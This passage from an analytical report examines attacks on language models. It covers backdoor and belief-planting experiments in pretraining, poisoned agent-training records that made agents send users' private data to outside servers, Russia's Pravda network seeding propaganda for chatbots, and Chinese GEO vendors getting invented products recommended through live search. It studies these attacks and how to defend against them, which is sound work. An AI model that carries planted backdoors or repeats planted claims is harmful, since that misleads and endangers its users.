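| Produce gibberish | Yes | Lasted, on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
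| Repeat a private prompt | Yes | Lasted; above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models |
| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers, though answers often became incoherent |
| Prefer a product or believe a falsehood | No | Lasted, as a consistent lean towards the planted answer |

One of the falsehoods was that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. To test for them, the researchers gave the model two prewritten answers and checked which one it rated as more probable. Those ratings can shift without changing what most users read. The researchers also tried smaller amounts of poison, down to 0.0001%, but only for gibberish. Neither that test nor the low-count result directly measures how much text it takes to plant a belief.

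Graf and colleagues have since partly filled this gap. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% poison, the base models picked the favoured company about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples reduced this shift to 7.4 points in the smallest model, and to 0.9 and 2.6 points in the two largest. When the planted text looked most like ordinary writing, the two largest models showed no measurable shift after fine-tuning.

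Their figures also allow a rough check on whether an untriggered change depends on the number or the share of poisoned tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a large model with a small share of poison trained on about as many poisoned tokens as a small model with a large share.

| Model | Share of poison | Amount of poison | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
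| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | about 260,000 tokens | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.001% | about 280,000 tokens | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | about 2.6 million tokens | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.01% | about 2.8 million tokens | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

Before fine-tuning, models trained on similar amounts of poison shifted by similar amounts, even though its share of their training data differed tenfold. Other pairs of models fit this pattern less well, and model size varied along with the share. This is therefore only weak evidence that a large dataset may not protect a base model from planted preferences any better than from backdoors. In this experiment, fine-tuning provided the protection, and it protected the larger models more.

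It isn't clear why belief manipulation lasted in models of up to 7 billion parameters in one study and nearly vanished at 1.3 billion in the other. The two teams used different post-training data, and Graf and colleagues tested only three comparisons, all taken from the 100 that Zhang and colleagues had planted. Commercial post-training is much more extensive than either team's, which seems to favour the finding that manipulation nearly vanishes. But post-training does not erase everything a model learned in pretraining, or chatbots would know nothing. Training a chatbot to compare products even-handedly may remove a planted preference for Citroën, while a planted falsehood about an obscure border dispute may survive because nothing in post-training contradicts it. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Waight and colleagues in which further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media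 made models more favourable to the Chinese government. However, that media made up a much larger share of the training data than an outsider could hope to contribute to a full pretraining run.

Who can use the published numbers depends largely on whether the attack relies on a trigger. A backdoor suits someone who can supply the trigger later, such as a spy, a saboteur or a person who wants a chatbot without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues suggest a more innocent user, a publisher that puts the trigger on its own pages so that chatbots cannot make use of them. Propagandists and advertisers need to reach strangers who have never heard of the trigger. The figure of 250 documents is for backdoors, so it may encourage them to try, but they can't learn from it how much to write or whether the result will last.

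### Training on agents' browsing

Banerjee and Aarne's rule that poisoning post-training data generally takes an insider may be becoming less reliable. Developers increasingly have a strong "teacher" agent browse websites or use software tools, then fine-tune a smaller model on records of what the teacher did. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, argue that an outsider who controls something the teacher encounters can influence those records without access to the developer's data.

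The tests covered two simulated settings, tool use with 5% of the training records poisoned and web browsing with 2.3% poisoned. When the trigger appeared, the fine-tuned agents sent users' private information to an outside server in 100% of the tool-use tasks and about 92% of the web tasks. Before fine-tuning, the trigger had worked on 17% of the tool-use tasks and 41% of the web tasks, so the models were already fairly easy to mislead.

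The experiment shows what happens if the teacher encounters the planted material often enough. Boisvert and colleagues controlled the simulated websites and tools themselves, so they could not measure how often a real developer's agents would visit a stranger's page. That frequency is the inclusion rate at a different stage of training. All their backdoors needed triggers, so the result matters more to thieves and saboteurs than to anyone spreading a message.

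### Whether access or count helps an outsider more

Publications about access probably help an outsider more than publications about the count, although the count and the inclusion rate matter equally in the arithmetic. An outsider who doesn't know the count can write more than necessary with little extra effort, but that doesn't help if there is no way to get the text into the dataset. Knowledge about access is also useful whatever the planted text is meant to do, while the published counts apply only to backdoors.

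Access papers differ a lot in how much they help an attacker. Carlini and colleagues described routes that made inclusion in the datasets concerned nearly certain, where an attacker could previously only hope for it, for the price of a restaurant meal. No other publication discussed here changed as much for an outsider with little money. The comment study describes a route that is unlikely to work and rules out advertisements, which saves an attacker some effort. A government with its own news agency could have guessed the result of the state-media count.

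Count papers are worse in one respect, because their uplift lasts longer. An access weakness is often specific, so a maintainer who hears of it can sometimes remove it, as the maintainers of six of the ten image datasets did. The uplift from an access paper shrinks as these fixes spread. A developer cannot patch a model's ability to learn a backdoor from a few hundred examples, so an attacker who reads about it today can still use it against next year's model. If someone later finds a reliable way into web-scale text data, the low-count result will make that route far more useful to attackers, because they will need to insert only a few hundred documents.

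Propagandists and advertisers still lack a way to make an untriggered change outlast post-training in a large model, and neither kind of paper provides one. Their prose already passes the filters, and the larger operations already have websites that developers collect for training data. A paper that showed how to make such a change last with a small amount of ordinary-looking text would help them more than any further reduction in the number of poisoned documents needed.

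## A state influence operation: the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Hardly anyone reads them, and several research groups think their main purpose is to influence chatbots. The network was publishing thousands of articles a day well before Souly and colleagues published the 250-document result in October 2025, so it is a useful case for asking what a well-resourced propagandist could still learn from poisoning research.

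### The network and its readers

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first identified the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counts about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries and dates the launch to April 2022 (*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, counts 87 sites and dates the launch to 2014 (*Link by link*, 2025). According to both, the sites mostly copy material from pro-Russian Telegram channels and Russian news organisations, above all the state agency TASS.

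Estimates of the output also vary. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated 3.6 million articles a year by extrapolating from a sample of sites that published about 20,000 every two days. That may be too high for 2024, because *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), counted 3.7 million over the network's whole history. Briefly's *Hundreds of English-language websites link to pro-Kremlin propaganda* cites researchers who recorded about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. The growth has not continued everywhere. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, the German broadcaster NDR found that the German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, roughly 730 a day, but averaged only about 100 a day in June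 2026.

The main evidence that the network targets chatbots is that its sites serve people so badly. One English-language site had an average of 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, American Sunlight Project researchers describe sites with no search function, faulty scrolling and obvious mistranslations. The project concluded in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network "appears to be set up" to flood language models. It called the tactic LLM grooming, which means publishing large amounts of propaganda so that language models absorb or cite it. The term covers both data poisoning and retrieval manipulation, which has caused much of the confusion about what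 the network has achieved.

This is an inference from the design of the sites, and other explanations fit too. A contractor judged by the number of articles it publishes might also build shoddy sites that nobody reads. *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* mentions researchers who think the network is a performance meant to convince Western observers that Russia has influence. If the network did start in April 2022, it predates ChatGPT's release that November, so influencing chatbots can hardly have been its original purpose. The English and German sites date from 2023, when that purpose would have made more sense.

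The most direct statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. At a round table there on 27 January 2025, he said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Nobody has shown that Dougan runs the Pravda network. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, thinks he very likely operates a different network, CopyCop, with support from Russian military intelligence. His remarks show what one Moscow propagandist believed and was telling Russian officials.

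### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on 15 false stories from the network. It asked about each story with an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and a prompt written to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false story, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers, or 12%, linked to a Pravda article. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, although he had not banned it.

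Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). In April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, running each chatbot in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to Pravda sites, mostly with a warning about the claim or its source.

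The two teams agree better on links than their headline figures suggest. Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, five repeated obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories, and three dealt with well-known falsehoods. Since each prompt produced 32 answers, the published counts can be turned into rates:

- 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts linked to Pravda (9%)
- 20 of 160 answers to the obscure prompts did (12.5%)
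- none of the 96 answers to the well-known falsehoods did.

On the kind of question NewsGuard asked, its 12% was only slightly higher than what Alyukov and colleagues found. They could have reported anything from zero to 12.5% with a different mix of prompts.

The gap between 33% and 5% for repeating the claims is harder to explain. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were attempts to get misinformation out of the chatbot, and NewsGuard does not report how much of the 33% came from these prompts. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted answers that confirmed the claim. Timing may also have mattered, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test the month after NewsGuard had published, when chatbots could already find rebuttals of some of the same stories. In an informal retest published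 by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot called two of the stories NewsGuard had tested false and linked to fact-checkers.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared across all kinds of prompt. This is good evidence against a broad effect on chatbots, but weaker evidence against manipulation, because someone who invents a story also creates a data void. For example, newspapers would not report that Zelensky hadn't banned Truth Social until the rumour that he had was already spreading. The researchers accept that a campaign could exploit voids deliberately, but doubt that this one does, because it republishes everything regardless of what Western media have covered. A network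 that republishes everything will still fill many voids, even if it doesn't target them.

Two audits from 2026 fit this account. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose topics where it had already established a data void. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. The British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a single Russian outlet under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims, another 31% used them without naming their origin, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

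| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers | Repeated or supported the claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories, with a third of the prompts written to elicit misinformation | 450 | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, from well-known falsehoods to obscure details | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned outlet | about 3,000 | about 17% |
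| GDI, October 2026 | Contested topics with little mainstream coverage | 256 | about 70% |

None of these percentages measures how often ordinary users meet propaganda, because none of the teams sampled ordinary questions. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month in the EU. It starts from the number of people who use chatbots for news, narrows this to Ukraine with Google search data, and converts visits into answers. The final step needs the share of answers that are Russian-influenced. The audits put comparable shares anywhere between 5% and 70%, so the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

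### Live search or training?

Most of what the audits found came from live search. One chatbot told NewsGuard that fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit the next month, too soon for a developer to have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model, so the chatbot must have found the page by searching. People also follow such links. According to 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*, Claude supplied almost 10% of the referrals to one Pravda site in late 2025, though the site's audience was so small that this was not many people.

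To test how search affects answers, Li and colleagues, whose count of state media appeared in the previous section, gave four models passages from state media and asked which country disputed territories such as Crimea belong to. The answers moved away from Wikipedia's account in 8 of 16 settings and closer to it in only two. When the passages came from one country's media alone, answers to the same question differed more between languages, especially if the passages were English articles written for foreigners. Mixing the media of all the countries that claimed a territory made the answers more consistent. The models were from 2024, so the exact sizes of these effects may be out of date, but the pattern matches the audits' finding that planted pages affect answers most when no other sources appear in the search results.

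A developer can weaken this effect by blocking the sites. NewsGuard objects that the network keeps adding new domains and that the same stories also appear on the Russian sites it copies from. Even so, blocking works immediately and requires no retraining.

Different evidence would be needed to show that a model had learned from the network's text in training. A researcher would have to turn search off and ask about stories published before the model's training data ends, preferably stories that appeared nowhere else. If the model could continue an article word for word from its opening sentence, the text was almost certainly in the training data. To show that the text had changed the opinions in the model's answers, the researcher would also need to compare the model with a similar one trained without the text. This is because a model can recite an article without agreeing with it in other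 answers, and may have absorbed a claim even if it can't recite any article.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab then gave the opening sentences of known propaganda articles to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model could not reproduce articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages, so being in the archive was evidently not enough for an article to be reproduced.

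The test could not be run on the Pravda network itself, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, and few developers release large base models. DFRLab nevertheless announced that "LLM training data has already been compromised" and expects the 40,000 pages to skew future models. One of Common Crawl's regular releases holds about 2 billion pages. Even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up 0.002% of it before any filtering, a fiftieth of the 0.1% used in the main experiments on planted beliefs. Their share would be much larger among pages about a particular rumour, so an effect would be most likely to show there.

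The network's text can also spread through other websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. ISD found 919 websites that had linked to the network within a year. Of the 303 English-language sites it reviewed, 81%, including some well-known news outlets, treated the Pravda article as credible. A page that links to a Pravda article repeats at most a sentence or two of it, but is much more likely than the Pravda site to pass a developer's filters. Search engines also treat links as a sign of quality.

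### What state media have already done to models

There is better evidence about official media than about the Pravda network. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for documents that shared long runs of words with articles the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

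Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest copied or quoted the text. Twelve per cent of 1.64% is about 0.2%, the same share of Chinese pages that Li and colleagues traced to state outlets' own websites in a different dataset. The agreement may be partly luck, since the two teams used different lists of sites, but it suggests that a developer who filters state media by web address will miss most of the text.

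Commercial models had evidently learned from this material. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of its distinctive phrases when given the first ten words. To test the effect of such training, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on several kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model gave answers that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had the same effect, but it was weaker. The figure of 6,400 does not carry over to a full pretraining run, because the extra training used only the chosen text and the model's original training included little Chinese.

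The researchers then had human judges compare GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. On questions about China, the judges found the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, the split was about even. Chinese writing might be friendlier to China for reasons other than state control, so the team also checked 37 other countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, models tended to give more favourable answers about the government in the country's own language. This result is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive on its own. They also think the influence has so far been unintentional, because governments wrote for their citizens and the models learned from that writing.

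Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from Russia's official outlets in FineWeb, more than from any other country except the United States. That is roughly 200 times the number of English Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl, although FineWeb counts a page again whenever a new crawl collects it. Since the Pravda sites copy from some of the same outlets, their English pages can't have added much to what models learn about Russia's point of view. The network may matter more to Russia where a developer has blocked the official outlets, or in languages with little text online. Waight and colleagues expect media control to have the most influence in such languages, and the network publishes in several of them, including Irish.

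### What published research gave the operation

The low-count result can't have prompted the mass publishing, which had been going on for years when the result appeared in October 2025. Earlier poisoning papers probably didn't prompt it either. If NewsGuard's launch date is right, the network began before Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could tamper with web-scale datasets.

Dougan's remarks give some idea of what one operator believed in January 2025. He said that the more diverse the sources of information, the greater the "amplification", and complained that existing models had all learned from Western media. Anyone who had heard that chatbots learn from the web could have concluded that volume and variety matter. He did not suggest that a small number of documents might be enough.

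He did have a more personal reason for confidence. In July 2024, NewsGuard had reported that leading chatbots repeated his own false stories 32% of the time. Whether he had seen that report is unknown, but published audits like this can also encourage attackers. An operator can find out whether a trick works by questioning a chatbot, but a percentage from an independent Western company is more useful to a contractor who has to impress a funder. Alyukov and colleagues warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The network's output rose from 6,000 articles a day in 2024 to as many as 23,000 in May 2025, a period that includes the first reports on LLM grooming. The timing is consistent with those reports having encouraged the increase, but equally consistent with an expansion into Asia and Africa that was already under way.

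Nobody tied to the Pravda network appears to have commented publicly on the 250-document result. The nearest evidence concerns a different Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, which the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the agency's leaked plans, known as Project 2026. The plans included reference websites built for developers to scrape into training data, more than 200,000 pages aimed at Germany, and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. If the planners knew of the low-count result, they still planned to produce a large number of pages. The plans show that at least one Russian contractor now deliberately targets training data, while the design of the Pravda sites only suggests that intent.

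People who monitor propaganda have overstated the result. DFRLab wrote that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of highly capable models, and Centrum.cz wrote that 250 are enough to get information into a model. The experiment showed neither, since it tested a trigger that produced gibberish. A Russian official who believed these claims would conclude that the network had 160 times as many English pages in Common Crawl as it needed. That might help a contractor keep its funding, but it would not change what the contractor does, because software already produces the articles at almost no cost per page.

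DFRLab's own findings are probably more useful to such an operation than the document count. DFRLab explained, for instance, which design feature of Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese sites, had caused Common Crawl to store empty pages from them. That information about access is specific enough for an operation to act on. Developers can also use the study to identify which sites to look for in their data.

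### Would a state switch to a few backdoors?

Needing fewer documents would help a state hide an attack more than it would help it save money. Researchers who study Russian propaganda know the Pravda sites, and the developers of TildeOpen screen out such material. A few hundred documents on websites with no visible tie to Russia would be much harder to notice. A state that wanted a backdoor would therefore have good reason to plant it separately from its mass publishing.

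A propagandist's audience will never type a secret trigger, so planting a backdoor would fall to a sabotage or espionage unit rather than the web company in Crimea. Such a unit may prefer to recruit someone inside an AI developer instead. A backdoor also wouldn't replace the mass publishing, which reaches users through live search within days.

A propagandist could try to get around the problem by using a topic as the trigger, so that the model repeats the planted story whenever a user mentions a certain politician. The low-count result probably does not apply to a well-known politician, because clean text mentions such a person constantly, whereas it almost never contained the experiment's trigger. An obscure official or an invented scandal is closer to the experiment, because the planted documents may be nearly all the training data on the subject, which creates a data void like those in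 search results. No one appears to have tested whether a few hundred documents would make a model present such a story as true, or whether the effect would outlast post-training. If so, the Pravda network may already have planted some of these stories in models without trying, by republishing claims from Telegram that no newspaper thought worth denying.

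## Commercial manipulators: the fake wristband on China's 315 Gala

On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster, CCTV, showed someone deliberately creating a data void and filling it with advertising. The segment aired on the 315 Gala, a yearly programme that exposes companies that cheat consumers. It dealt with generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing and placing web content so that chatbots mention or recommend a client. CCTV called the abuse of GEO "poisoning", but the chatbots repeated the planted advertising within hours, much too soon for any of them to have been trained on it.

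### An invented wristband

CCTV's account of the segment appears in 环球网's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”*. An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping site and entered the details of a nonexistent fitness wristband, the Apollo-9, whose features included "quantum entanglement sensing". The software wrote more than a dozen promotional articles, with invented customer feedback and a top industry ranking, and posted two of them.

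Two hours later the insider asked a chatbot what the Apollo-9 was like. The chatbot described the invented features, said the band would suit older users, and cited one of the two articles as its source. The software then posted 11 more articles over three days. When the insider asked for a good health wristband without naming one, two chatbots listed the Apollo-9 near the top. In *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, Cheng (2026) instead says that CCTV's reporters invented the product and that both recommendations came within hours. CCTV's account is more detailed and probably more reliable.

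The result after three days is more impressive. When a question names an invented product, only invented pages match it, so a chatbot that searches will almost certainly find them. A request for wristbands in general should bring up real reviews of real products, and the fake one still got onto the list. But CCTV didn't report how many times the insider had asked, which matters because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. A Chinese industry standard published in September 2026 requires at least 30 runs before a vendor reports a result, according to Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*. The demonstration proves that a handful of articles can get a fake product onto a chatbot's list, but it doesn't show how often this works.

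Other reporters had similar success. 星岛头条's *AI植入广告︱百元可上生成式引擎推荐榜 虚假机构排名越名牌* (2026) describes a test by The Paper, a Chinese news site, whose reporter paid a vendor 100 yuan (under $15) to promote an invented cosmetic clinic. Half a day later, a chatbot ranked the clinic first among reliable clinics in one district of Wuxi. 浙江法治报's *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026) mentions a reporter who invented a smart cup with a brand name that sounds like the Chinese for "all fake". Several chatbots recommended it within hours and added made-up shop prices.

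Chatbots from outside China have the same weakness. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* recounts how Thomas Germain of the BBC used the same approach to present himself as the best hot-dog eater in journalism. No genuine page ranks journalists by the hot dogs they eat, so the topic was an almost complete data void. The wristband and the clinic had real competitors, so the Chinese tests are better evidence of what a paying client could expect.

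### What the vendors charge and promise

Vendors sell GEO openly on Chinese shopping sites. A three-month subscription costs between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project (2026), a research group that follows the Chinese press. Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that one vendor charged 3,600 yuan a quarter for each keyword and promised that several chatbots would recommend the client by name within seven working days.

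A vendor CCTV identified only as Wang said his company had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any platform. He was talking to a potential customer, so he may have exaggerated. He also said the chatbots' algorithms change every week and the rankings change with them, so his company has to keep publishing articles for as long as the client wants to be recommended. This is more believable because it makes the service less attractive.

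Li, who runs the company behind the Liqing software, explained the demand by comparing it with advertising. An answer about mobile phones has room for five or perhaps ten brands. He said a phone maker that may spend over 100 million yuan a year on advertisements might as well spend a few million on "poison". He added that his trade could damage a competitor's reputation, and that every business likes the service and hopes nobody else will use it. If he is right, businesses spend much of the money cancelling out what their rivals have published.

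Nobody knows how big the trade is. Lv cites an estimate of 34.9 billion yuan for the Chinese market in 2025, from the research firm iiMedia. *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026), from the research firm 易观分析, puts the market at 250 million yuan, about 140 times less. The two firms almost certainly counted different things, and neither figure separates fraud from honest GEO, such as a company publishing accurate product information in a form that chatbots can easily use.

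The most expensive service in this coverage is aimed at investors. According to an AI-generated summary on the website of Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, listed companies, their public relations firms and GEO vendors now meet before earnings announcements to decide what chatbots should tell people who ask about the results. The vendors check what chatbots currently answer, then publish material that supports the company's preferred version. They charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter and guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask will see that version. It is hard to see how a vendor could verify this, since it has no access to other people's conversations. Still, an investor may act on a misleading answer within minutes, so a company can gain from one even if the chatbot gives a better answer the following week.

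### Why "poisoning" was the wrong word

All the evidence points to retrieval manipulation through live search, and nothing in CCTV's account suggests that the fake wristband changed any model's weights. The chatbot named the first article as its source when the article was only two hours old. Wang's weekly upkeep also fits, because search results change far more often than models do. In January 2026, Global Times reporters 陈, 杨 and 王 likewise described the product as priority placement in the results of chatbots' web searches, in *《环球时报》记者调查采访GEO服务公司*.

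The Chinese word for poisoning, *toudu*, is broader than data poisoning. 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) defines it as putting false or harmful information into a model's training, its searches or its use of other software. In the article, Lian Yunbo, of a Chinese government research institute for information technology, advises against treating these as the same problem. He would first ask whether the problem arose while the model was learning or while the chatbot was collecting material for an answer. He compares GEO to a doctored reference library.

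CCTV had other reasons to use the word "poisoning". Li used it himself on camera, and China Media Project points out that it also suited the politics of the moment. Four days before the broadcast, Miao Wei, a senior political adviser, had warned in the Communist Party's main newspaper of "model poisoning" and "value infiltration", a phrase that officials associate with hostile Western forces. China Media Project thinks his article and the broadcast were part of one coordinated campaign.

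The loose wording has since led people to apply research on training to a trade that works through search. *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, states that marketing firms poison "AI training data". Caixin Global's summary correctly explains that the chatbots search the web, but then cites the 250-document result as confirmation of how serious the problem is. The insider needed one article to get the Apollo-9 described and at most 13 to get it recommended, so a vendor who took 250 as the number required would write about 20 times as many articles as needed.

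### After the broadcast

The chatbots' developers were the first to respond. According to Cheng, ByteDance said that such systems had not affected its chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba said that they had not affected the core reasoning of its model, Qwen. Alibaba's statement may well be true, but it does not address the complaint, because planted search results can mislead a chatbot without any change to its model. These also may not have been company statements. 世界新聞網's *315晚會打假／AI大模型遭「投毒」 付費洗腦成灰色產業鏈* adds a reply from DeepSeek that begins "as an AI model", which sounds as if a reporter had asked the chatbots themselves.

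Thanh Niên's *Vụ 'đầu độc AI' gây phẫn nộ ở Trung Quốc* reports that social media companies removed the accounts linked to Liqing. In the following months, the Chinese internet regulator made AI data poisoning a main target of a clean-up campaign. Johnson's *Regulating AI Marketing In China* (2026) explains that China had no law specifically about GEO, but that officials and lawyers mostly thought existing laws against false advertising and unfair competition would cover the abuses.

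The penalties have been small so far. IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款* describes two cases, one in Shenzhen and one in Beijing, in which local regulators fined a GEO vendor 50,000 yuan. The Beijing company had published invented figures about itself, including a 99% renewal rate. At 3,600 yuan per keyword, a vendor earns back such a fine with 14 keywords in one quarter.

The industry also wrote rules for itself. The China Association of Commercial Advertising drew up the five-part September standard with search companies, content platforms and marketing firms. The standard forbids vendors to promise "absolute control of model output" and requires every contract to list what the vendor cannot guarantee. It is voluntary, so it will mainly affect vendors whose clients insist on it.

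Changes to search could do more. An official of the China Advertising Association told the Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek now sorts its sources into tiers. Government sites, official brand sites and central state media are at the top, licensed local and trade media come next, and personal accounts without a news licence count as high-risk. The two articles that started the Apollo-9 affair were on an unlicensed personal account. But an employee of one vendor told the same newspaper that the vendor also pays for space on news sites, including local and trade media. If other vendors do the same, the tiers may do more to raise the price of manipulation than to reduce it.

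Three months after the gala, the newspaper found that the business had survived and that the exposure had made more people aware of it. Vendors had changed their vocabulary and now offered "source management" and better "cognitive accuracy". Wang Dingtao, who follows the trade for an industry association, said clients were clearer after the broadcast about what they wanted from chatbots. CCTV had told a national audience that the trick worked, how quickly it worked, and which software it used. The broadcast probably encouraged more attempts at manipulation among potential clients than any research paper has.

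### What research gave the trade

The trade takes its name from a 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, which coined "generative engine optimization" and measured how changes to a web page affect its visibility in AI-written answers. The Chinese security company 奇安信 considers the paper the founding work of the field, according to its study pack for a school competition, *2026 天枢杯青少年人工智能安全创新大赛 赛题一* (2026). But none of the vendors quoted in coverage of the gala mentions the paper or any other academic research.

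The name GEO helps a small agency present an old trick as a new discipline, and helps clients find the agency. The vendors' methods seem to come from search engine optimization, the long-established business of getting web pages to rank highly in search results. Wang Sheng, a manager at the website of the People's Daily, told the Beijing Youth Daily that a lot of so-called GEO still follows the same logic, with vendors spreading material across many sites and hoping that a model will pick it up.

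Vendors can also find out for themselves what works. According to Wang Dingtao, a vendor asks the chatbots about a client before starting, publishes its articles, and asks again. If the brand now appears in the answer, the vendor has delivered what it sold. The vendor in the Shenzhen case had a "GEO analysis system" for testing which kinds of content chatbots preferred. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, counterfactual possession is very high, because an agency that had never read an academic paper could learn the essentials in an afternoon for the price of a few articles. Someone experimenting with pretraining would have to wait months for each result or pay to train a model.

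Marketing firms publish their own studies too. Ahrefs, which sells tools for this kind of work, examined the sources that ChatGPT relied on when it recommended products and services. BGR reports that about 67% were blogs or online lists. Of the more than 1,000 blog posts cited, nearly 80% had been updated that year. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT prefers recent pages, since companies often update their product lists anyway. But a vendor can act on the result immediately, which makes it more useful to the trade than Souly and colleagues' finding.

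The September standard may be useful in the same way. It explains how to measure a brand's visibility and how misleading a small number of runs can be. If a vendor asks only five times, a brand that really appears in half of all answers will often seem to have risen or fallen by 20 percentage points. The standard is meant to protect clients from meaningless reports, but a dishonest vendor can use the same method to find out which of its fake reviews are working.

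### Would a seller pay for a lasting change?

A vendor that promises results in seven working days can't use pretraining. The developer would first have to collect the articles, train a model on them and release it. A three-month contract would probably run out before the client saw any results, and the product might no longer be on sale by then. Vendors also have a reason to prefer search, because Wang's weekly upkeep brings clients back to pay again. If a brand preference lasted for the life of a model, the vendor could sell it only once and couldn't remove it if the client stopped paying.

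Some sellers might still want a lasting change to the model. Some chatbots answer without searching, and sellers can influence those answers only through the model's training. Car makers, insurers and drug companies sell the same brands for decades and could wait a year for results. A company with an old scandal might pay to have models describe it more favorably. Demand for training-data poisoning could also grow if source tiers and similar measures made search, the faster route, much harder to manipulate.

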